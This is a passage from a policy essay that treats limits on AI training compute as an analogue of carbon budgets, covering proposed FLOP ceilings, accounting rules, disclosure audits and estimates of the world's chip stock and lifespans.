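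A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably do little to stop the discovery of new methods, because it is more than 2,000 times the compute used to develop any technique in Barnett's catalogue. It would mainly end the gains from scaling up known methods. A cumulative budget that counted experiments would restrict research more, because each experiment would leave developers less compute for a final model. As Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, governments that want to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some AI research directly.

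### What a training run leaves behind

Knowledge is the most durable product of training research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes three techniques that helped DeepSeek train its V3 model with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model. DeepSeek published the techniques, so other developers can use them in every later run, even after a ten-year global pause in training.

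A training run also produces the model's parameters, or *weights*, which are stored in a computer file. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few chips can run it. Once a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, people can use the model without further training. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

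Developers can also use *distillation*, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Epoch AI article on software progress gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. If that ratio held at the frontier, one developer could train a teacher with 10²⁷ FLOP and ten others could each train a student with 3 × 10²⁵. Together they would produce eleven models of nearly equal ability with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, instead of the 1.1 × 10²⁸ needed to train all eleven from scratch. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, so the ratio for a modern frontier model could be quite different.

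Distillation is less useful for making a model more capable than its teacher. A compute ceiling can therefore still limit the most capable model while distillation multiplies the models just below it. This mainly increases the risk of misuse, since every student model gives someone else access to nearly the same abilities. The number of dangerous models could rise even if the world stayed within a compute budget.

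### Deleting a model as repayment

Carbon removal can make up for overshooting a carbon budget because carbon dioxide from any source is the same, so a tonne captured in Iceland can offset a tonne emitted in India.

Nobody can undo training compute once it has been used. Switching off chips next year would avoid new training but wouldn't affect the models that already exist. The closest equivalent to carbon removal would be to delete a model and return its training compute to the budget.

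The credit for deleting a model would be hard to set. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, deletes it three years later when it is obsolete, and gets all 10²⁷ FLOP back. If efficiency has tripled every year, the company can now train a far more capable model, one that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Regulators could instead credit only the compute now needed to replace the deleted model, 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that is exactly enough to train the same model again.

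Inspectors also can't confirm that a model is gone. Training software spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and notes that a developer could extract its own weights more easily than an outside thief could. Even an honest company could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Carbon storage can also fail, for example when a planted forest burns, but that loss is visible in satellite images.

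Even if every copy disappeared, the methods, the models distilled from it and any training data it had produced would remain. Deletion can still make people safer, particularly when a company has just trained a dangerous model and few copies exist. A government could reasonably require deletion, but should not give back any of the budget in return.

Better defences against existing models are closer to sea walls than to carbon dioxide removal, because the dangerous models still exist. A compute budget has no counterpart to removal, so governments can't plan to exceed it and return to it later, as they now expect to do with the 1.5 °C warming limit. They would have to stop a dangerous training run before it finished.

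## Setting a number for a compute budget

To stop a dangerous training run before it finishes, governments need to agree on a limit in advance. Researchers have proposed several, and the highest limit for a single run is a thousand times the lowest. Climate scientists derive a carbon budget from how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes, but nobody has derived a compute limit from the risk per FLOP. Researchers mostly defend the numbers they propose as cautious or practical.

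### Ceilings on a single run

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. They argue that the ceiling should be low because nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model takes, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Training two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the treaty, people could keep using such models but could not train new ones that large.

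The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 35 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would take three weeks to perform 10²² FLOP and more than five years to perform 10²⁴. A group with that many chips could therefore break the monitoring rule in secret, but would find it very hard to break the ban.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a "pause button" that would block training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, lists the proposal as a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP, but *Toward a Global Regime* gives 10²⁵ as an example of the figures that proposals often cite and describes it as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to base the threshold on compute rather than on tests of dangerous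 abilities because a test can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to revise a compute threshold. Experts would run broad capability tests and adjust the threshold when a new model matched the previous best with less compute. Because such tests are imprecise, the experts would add a substantial safety margin. This could keep the threshold up to date as methods improve, but it doesn't provide the starting value.

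*Keep the Future Human* proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit covers all the compute behind a model's output, including what the model uses to produce an answer, so a developer could not avoid it entirely by moving work from training to inference. The essay describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that inspectors can measure. The ceiling is meant as a backstop against superintelligence. According to the essay, a compute limit probably won't prevent human-level AI from causing serious disruption unless the limit is quite low. It proposes other rules for that danger, including strict legal liability for developers.

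*How to Catch a GPU* lists the same ceiling for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues that would channel all frontier development through one international body. The last column of the table shows how long the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 35 per cent of full speed, would take to reach each ceiling.

| Proposal | Ban above | Approval or monitoring above | Time for OpenAI's chips to reach the ban |
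|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 28 minutes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none listed | 5 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 19 days |

The thousandfold gap comes partly from different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, while *Keep the Future Human* proposes its compute ceiling mainly to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence.

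Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce its risks. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose 10²⁵ to catch the most advanced models of the time. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, largely because officials can examine only a limited number of models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They also discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would keep the number of models manageable, but it couldn't limit the size of models because the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a bigger one.

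### A growth limit modelled on the 2 °C target

The proposal to let training runs grow by no more than 58 per cent a year dates from 2023. The rate is 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, since 10^0.2 ≈ 1.58, and the limit for any one model is

largest permitted run in year *Y* = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022)) FLOP.

This gives a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for 2022, 6.3 × 10²⁴ for 2026, 10²⁵ for 2027 and 10²⁷ for 2037. OpenAI used an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Under this limit, the company would have had to wait until 2029.

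The formula starts from 2022 because, if it started from the largest model on the day governments signed, developers who wanted a looser limit would gain by prolonging the talks and training bigger models in the meantime.

The proposal deliberately gives no justification for 0.2, so that people with different worries can support the same figure. Its model is the 2 °C target, which gave governments, companies and campaigners a shared goal before they had agreed on how to reach it. A simple number can do the same for compute. But when governments chose 2 °C, and later 1.5 °C, scientists could tell them roughly what each would mean for sea levels, harvests and heatwaves. Nobody can say how much safer the world would be if training runs grew by 58 per cent a year instead of 100 per cent.

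The limit also adjusts for efficiency. If a major new method halves the FLOP needed for a given test score, each FLOP used with that method counts double. If the rule covered all algorithmic progress and efficiency tripled every year, the permitted number of actual FLOP would be multiplied by 1.58 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53 each year. The largest permitted run would shrink by almost half each year, even though the limit appears to allow growth.

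### A cap on the share of compute spent on research

A newer idea is to limit the fraction of its chips a company may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes this and gives the hypothetical example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under a cap, the company would shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers, safety research and checks for misuse.

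They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems take over AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable agreement. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

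The delay might be so short because a fixed share of a growing stock of chips also grows. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but OpenAI's stock of chips grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that pace, 15 per cent of the company's chips would equal 64 per cent of its earlier stock after little more than a year. This calculation leaves out much that matters, including how far AI speeds up research.

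The cap also permits far more computation than one might expect from a per-run ceiling. If OpenAI used 15 per cent of its end-2025 chips for research at 35 per cent of full speed, it would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, nearly three times the highest ceiling in the table.

Another way to judge the cap is by its effect on the search for better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

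software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With labour unchanged, a 4.3-fold cut in research compute would roughly halve the rate of progress. The true effect could be larger, because some of the labour now comes from AI systems that run on the same chips. Tadepalli applies the model to an estimate by METR that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more chips, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share falls below half. This result favours rules that restrict research compute, but it depends on what Anthropic did with its chips.

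Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a reason to doubt that capabilities research is the best source of compute for safety work. Gan models a regulator who wants to minimise the total risk of catastrophe as AI developers approach the end of a period of rapid progress. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator must meet a deadline for every step in capability, so the model excludes a long pause by assumption. The percentages also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

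Some people who favour slowing AI would instead restrict what companies do with their best models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months, from the end of its training. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as such a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research at once and a lag has more lasting effects.

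### What counts towards the total

A cumulative budget needs a rule for which operations count. Existing law defines the compute of one model, and the definitions differ.

- The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". One of its recitals, which explain the law, says this covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and it names synthetic data generation as an example.
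- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". It counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

California's mention of integers closes a loophole. Some experimental models replace most decimal multiplications with simpler operations, which a strict count of FLOP would miss. Erben and colleagues suggest that one such design could lower the count from the usual 6 operations per parameter per token to 0.16. They infer this figure from the energy the design saves, which is a doubtful way to count operations, but a developer with a fixed allowance would have a strong reason to try it.

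For unclear cases under the European law, Erben and colleagues would count computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They count a model's own practice attempts because these would be much less useful for training a different model. They don't count a reusable collection of synthetic text, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests it should count. *Keep the Future Human* includes the compute used to prepare data and to train any "teacher" model that produced the data.

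Suppose a developer's chips perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year on a new model and the research behind it. The table shows how much of this compute each rule counts, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The synthetic text comes from an older model that took 20 units to train the year before.

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | EU recital | *Keep the Future Human* | World budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
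| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Generating synthetic text | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Abandoned large run | 0 | unclear | 0 | 15 |
| Small experiments | 0 | unclear | 0 | 30 |
| Training the older model | 0 | unclear | 20 | 0 (counted last year) |
| Total | 51 | at least 55 | 75 | 100 |

California's definition would probably also give 51. A world budget would count nearly twice as much, because it would include the experiments and the abandoned run. If it left out abandoned runs, a developer could train a model, learn from it and then report the run as abandoned.

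*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives a further reason to limit experiments. If an agreement delays only large training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods that nobody has used at full scale. Lifland calls this backlog a "software overhang". Spies could steal the methods before regulators approve a large run, and capability could jump once they do approve one.

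A global compute budget is in one respect easier to measure than the compute of a single model. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates, which capture everything the chips do but can't attribute it to particular techniques. That is a drawback when measuring a single model, but it hardly matters for a global total, which includes every technique anyway.

Some shortcuts that are harmless when measuring a single model's compute would make a global budget inaccurate. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of a model's compute. Omitting a fifth hardly matters for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten. But if every developer left out a fifth of a world total of 10²⁸ FLOP, the missing compute would be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for two runs at the highest proposed ceiling.

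### Logging and disclosure

Someone would have to record all this computation as it happens. Lifland proposes *verified compute allocation disclosures*, in which a company regularly reports how it uses its chips and outside auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean describe how a company could produce these reports.

The company first logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs, it also records who is responsible and where to find the code and data. For jobs where a model answers questions, it records which model ran and whether the output is used in training. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Any job that makes AI more capable goes under capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The company adds up the hours in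 each category, estimates how long its chips sat idle, and publishes each category's share.

The same log could supply the entries for a cumulative budget. One H100-hour at 35 per cent of full speed is

10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

so 10²⁷ FLOP takes roughly 800 million H100-hours. A budget would also need the totals in hours, because a share alone doesn't show how much a company has used.

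The longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's own website, suggests a report every two weeks. Each report would include an estimated error rate and describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, from those the company classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic method isn't robust enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that meant six percentage points of a company's compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent.

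The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. For example, research into why a model makes mistakes may make it both safer and more useful. A company under a cap would want to call such work safety research, and an auditor would have to judge its likely effects.

### Forecasts of the compute needed for dangerous AI

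The carbon formula converts a temperature limit into tonnes of emissions. A compute budget would need a forecast of the training compute at which a model gains a dangerous ability. The best-known forecasts instead estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that can do most human work, but a model might help someone build a weapon long before it reaches that point.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, based its forecast on comparisons with biology. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra estimated that animal brains performed around 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She gave more weight to values between these two figures, which differ by 17 orders of magnitude. By comparison, the top of the likely range for the TCRE is 2.3 times the bottom. Developers have passed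 10²⁴ FLOP many times since 2020 without producing AI that can do all human work, so the lifetime figure was too low for that purpose.

Tom Davidson later used the same approach to forecast how fast AI would take over work. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that the forecast ranks every AI by the effective compute used to train it and assumes that more effective compute means more intelligence. One of the forecast's central questions is how much more compute it takes to train AI that can automate the whole economy than AI that can automate a fifth of it. If the gap is only tenfold, a compute ceiling set ten times too high could allow the whole transition.

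Forecasts also go out of date as methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold over six years. A forecast of 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods would therefore become about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2026 methods.

### A worked budget

With an invented danger line, it is possible to follow the steps of the carbon formula:

remaining budget = (danger line ÷ safety factor) − compute already used.

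Suppose governments agree that nobody should train a model that can do AI research without human help. Experts' middle estimate is that training such a model would take 10²⁷ FLOP in a single run with current methods, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the exponent follows a bell curve centred on 27 with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a two-in-three chance that the compute needed is between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

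The carbon formula subtracts 7 Gt for feedbacks that its other terms miss. For compute, the estimate of the danger line could be wrong by a multiple, so the safety margin has to divide the estimate instead of being subtracted from it. The size of the divisor depends on how sure governments want to be that the limit is below the true danger line.

| Chance that the limit is below the danger line | Safety factor | Limit |
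|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 67% | 2.8 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 83% | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 95% | 44 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 99% | 212 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Raising the chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C from 50 to 83 per cent cuts the carbon budget from 130 to 30 Gt, a factor of about four. The same change in probability cuts the compute limit by a factor of nine. If governments accept only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the line, the limit falls to around 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. People who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether the limit should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP, because they accept different risks.

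The last term, the compute already used, has no simple counterpart. Past emissions from every source use up the carbon budget, but ten separate models don't add up to one model ten times the size. Past compute still matters because a developer can continue training a model it already has. If the danger line is 10²⁷ FLOP and a company owns a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶, it needs only another 4 × 10²⁶ to reach the line. For a budget that starts today, the amount to subtract is therefore the compute used to train the largest existing model.

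### Why the total has to stay below the danger line

If governments accepted 10²⁷ FLOP as the danger line for a single training run and set a world budget of 10²⁸, developers could use that budget to train a hundred models at 10²⁶ each or one model at ten times the danger line. On its own, a world budget would guarantee that no run reaches the line only if the budget itself were below 10²⁷.

If training runs become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, a total budget small enough to prevent one would allow at most nine models of 10²⁶ FLOP, with nothing left for experiments. Yet a hundredth 10²⁶ FLOP model would be no closer to that threshold than the first. A per-run ceiling just below 10²⁷ FLOP would prevent the dangerous run without limiting the number of smaller ones.

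In practice, no single developer would control the whole budget. Governments could divide 10²⁸ FLOP equally among 20 companies, giving each 5 × 10²⁶, and no company could then train a model from scratch that reached the line unless it obtained another's share. But each company's share would then cap its largest run, and the world total would add no further protection.

A budget for total compute can still be useful alongside a ceiling on each training run. With a ceiling just below 10²⁷ FLOP and a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP, the world could train about ten of the largest permitted models, or fewer if developers also ran many experiments. The budget would limit how many organisations have a powerful model and slow the search for better methods.

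### Whether 10²⁷ FLOP is already spent

If the budget covers all frontier training so far, the world has almost certainly used it up. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP each by the start of 2027, which implies a total of more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some of those models may share a base model, which would lower the total, but the estimate also leaves out failed runs and experiments.

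A single training run may also have passed the 10²⁷ FLOP line. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, one passed 10²⁷ around the end of 2025, and the largest is now near 5 × 10²⁷. This is an extrapolation, because most leading companies no longer publish the figures needed to confirm it.

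If it is right, even a budget that starts today is negative:

10²⁷ − 5 × 10²⁷ = −4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Either the danger line is higher than 10²⁷ FLOP, or a dangerous model already exists. No catastrophe has happened, which is some evidence for a higher line, but not strong evidence, because a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

Governments could respond by moving the line to 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same estimate, this would leave 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP before any safety margin, and the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could use all of it in a little over three months.

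## Chips as reserves: what reusability does to the calculation

People can burn a barrel of oil only once, but a chip that finishes one training run can start another straight away. The nearest counterpart to a fossil fuel reserve is the number of operations that existing chips could still perform before they fail or their owners retire them. This *remaining-life compute* is

number of chips × speed × utilisation × remaining life.

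Climate researchers estimate the "committed emissions" of power stations in much the same way, from each plant's size, rate of use and remaining lifetime.

A simple version starts from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, in a year of 31.5 million seconds they perform

(20.2 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

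Together, the chips would use up a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a day and a half. But the count is a year old, the assumed speed is too low for current training methods, and the calculation doesn't yet include how long chips last.

### How many chips there are

*How to Catch a GPU* describes the 20.2 million as chips, but Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, gives the same Epoch AI figure in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different because one chip can count as more than one H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

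Companies also need time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes three months. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the running stock grew at the same pace in 2026, it is now about 40 million.

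Epoch AI's records of data centres give a similar number. They cover 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, and the five largest hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, all 99 sites would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these records estimates that they cover 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 37 million. Coverage could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from 22 million to 57 million. This check is only partly independent, because the coverage estimate relies on chip sales.

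Like fossil fuel inventories, chip counts need auditing. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36 per cent. Some governments overstate their oil reserves to look rich, but chip owners under a compute limit would have a reason to underreport their chips.

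The speed needs correcting too. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers but almost 2 × 10¹⁵ on less precise 8-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. With 40 million H100-equivalents at the higher speed, the yearly total is

(40 × 10⁶) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP,

four times the simple estimate. All the chips together would now perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under nine hours.

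The 40 per cent figure is probably too high for the world's chips as a whole. Meta reached about 38 per cent in a large training run using 16-bit numbers, but data centres typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their full power because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. No developer could use all the chips at once. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and would need about ten days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

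### How long a chip lasts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. The evidence conflicts, and companies haven't run modern AI data centres long enough to settle the question.

Tom's Hardware reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that these chips last only one to three years under heavy use. It also cites Meta's records from training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, 148 faults in the chips and 72 in their memory interrupted the run. That is a fault in 1.3 per cent of the chips, or about 9 per cent a year. This rate probably overstates how many new chips are destroyed, since a chip can often be used again after a fault. Older chips may fail more often.

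Goedecke, a software engineer, collects evidence that chips last longer. Google has said it runs eight-year-old chips at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100 and first shipped in 2020. Both claims come from the companies themselves, but they would be hard to explain if most chips burned out within three years.

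Owners may also retire chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why. A data centre has a limited supply of electricity, and each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. Eventually an old chip earns less than its electricity and cooling cost, or takes up power that a new chip could use more profitably. This resembles the distinction between reserves and resources, because the chip can still compute but is no longer worth running at current prices.

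An agreement that stopped the production of new chips would move that line. Owners would run their old chips for longer because no better ones would come out to replace them, so remaining-life compute would rise. Better software can raise it too. The research firm Alpine Macro argues that software improvements can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at release (reported in Fortune, 2025).

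If the stock of running chips grew from 16 million to 40 million in the past year, 60 per cent of them are less than a year old, and their average age is about one year. The table shows how much computation they can still perform under different assumptions about how long chips last.

| How long chips last | Remaining-life compute |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 5 years | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
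| 6 years | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Until they break, at 9 per cent a year | about 10³¹ FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of five, which is a wide range for an inventory but small compared with the disagreement over the budget.

### The share off limits to frontier training

The equation for unextractable reserves now has a counterpart:

share off limits = 1 − budget ÷ remaining-life compute.

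For a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP and chips that last five years, this gives 1 − 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10³⁰), or 99.975 per cent. The comparable figure for oil was 58 per cent.

The share off limits depends on the length of the period. Over nine hours it is close to zero, because the chips need almost that long to use up the budget. Over 21 hours it is 58 per cent, the same as for oil, and over a year it is 99.9 per cent. For longer periods, it also depends on how many new chips factories make. In the next table, "steady" production means 40 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the present rate.

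| New production | FLOP available in one year | Share off limits | FLOP available in five years | Share off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 99.90% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 99.975% |
| Steady | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 99.93% | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 99.994% |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 99.94% | 1.1 × 10³² | 99.999% |

The budget is the same in every row, but it lets developers use 1/1,000 of the available compute in the top left case and about 1/100,000 in the bottom right. The highest growth rate might not last. Epoch AI points out that yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion.

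The share of oil left in the ground also depends on the date chosen. Welsby and his colleagues divided by the same 1,276 billion barrels for every year, so the share falls over time. With chips, a later date means a larger inventory, so the share that is off limits rises towards 100 per cent.

Unused compute also disappears, unlike unused oil. If a government seals an oilfield for four years, all the oil is still there when it reopens, but the chips in a data centre sealed for that long may be too outdated to be worth switching on. Chips that wear out mainly through use would keep more of their value in storage, though they would still fall behind newer ones.

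The fossil fuel calculation also identified particular deposits to leave unused, such as Canada's oil sands, but an inventory of chips can't show which ones to switch off. Although some chips are faster or use less electricity, a developer could use an entire 10²⁷ FLOP budget on almost any large group of them. A training limit therefore has to restrict what people do with chips.

### Whether fossil reserves are any more fixed

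Someone could object that fossil reserves aren't fixed either, since they grow with higher prices, new discoveries and better technology.

Oil reserves can grow, but there is an upper limit. In the 1.5 °C plan, producers extract 748 billion barrels of oil by 2050 and leave 81 per cent of oil resources in the ground, which implies total resources of about 3,900 billion barrels. If all of those resources became reserves, reserves would roughly triple and could then grow only if estimates of technically recoverable oil rose. At its recent growth rate, the stock of running chips triples in about 15 months. Limits on chip production, including electricity, money and factory space, restrict how fast the stock can grow, but there is no known final total.

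The objection is stronger as a criticism of percentages. A new oilfield raises the share of oil that must stay in the ground but doesn't change the carbon budget. Similarly, a new chip factory raises the share of compute that is off limits but doesn't make a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP any safer or more dangerous. In both cases, negotiations should therefore focus on the budget.

### Other uses for the same chips

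Chips barred from frontier training can still be used for other work. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, for example, they could keep running existing models.

Most AI chips are already used for something other than frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 per cent of the 16 million then running. The rest served smaller AI companies, ran openly available models, or selected posts and advertisements for social media. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. If the other four did the same, research and development at the leading developers used roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute.

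The companies that own this fifth could probably find other customers for it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Older chips can help meet this demand, since inference often doesn't need the latest hardware. Newer chips are also improving faster at inference than in FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A ban on frontier training might reduce demand later, if customers lost interest in models that stopped improving.

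Using chips for inference is the closest counterpart to using oil as feedstock, since each is an alternative use of a resource that a limit covers. Oil made into plastic mostly stays unburned, so those barrels can be subtracted from an inventory of oil. But a chip that runs inference during the day can train a model that night with only a change of software, so an inventory of chips has to include every chip that serves users.

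### Factories as the counterpart of wells

Chip factories may be a better counterpart to oil wells, because both add to supply and governments can restrict both. Chips behave much like reserves only if production stops. If it stopped today, the world would have a bounded stock of about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which would shrink as chips failed and owners retired them.

Even so, that stock is 4,000 times a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the last would stop at the end of 2031. If owners kept chips until they broke and 9 per cent of the remaining chips broke each year, the stock would take more than 70 years to shrink to a thousandth of its present size, and even then it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Old chips would surely fail faster than that, but closing the factories would still not quickly prevent a large training run.

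Nor could a production cap enforce such a budget by itself. Over five years at 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs

(2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) × 5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP,

so about 8,000 of them could use up the whole budget. At the present rate, the world's factories ship that much computing power in under two hours. To make the budget physically impossible to exceed, governments would have to prohibit nearly all AI chips, including those that only serve users.

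Limiting production can still slow the growth of computing power, and the industry is concentrated enough to make this practical. A model of chip supply would need limits on growth like those that Welsby et al. placed on oil and gas. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the tightest limits in 2025 were advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. But output can still jump, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, doubled the computing power of its shipments in one quarter.

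The comparison with wells fails because a factory doesn't run down a deposit. Unlike an oil company, which empties its field sooner by pumping faster, a chipmaker can produce more this year without reducing what it can produce next year. A factory has a capacity in chips per year, but no fixed total to use up.

### What owners would lose

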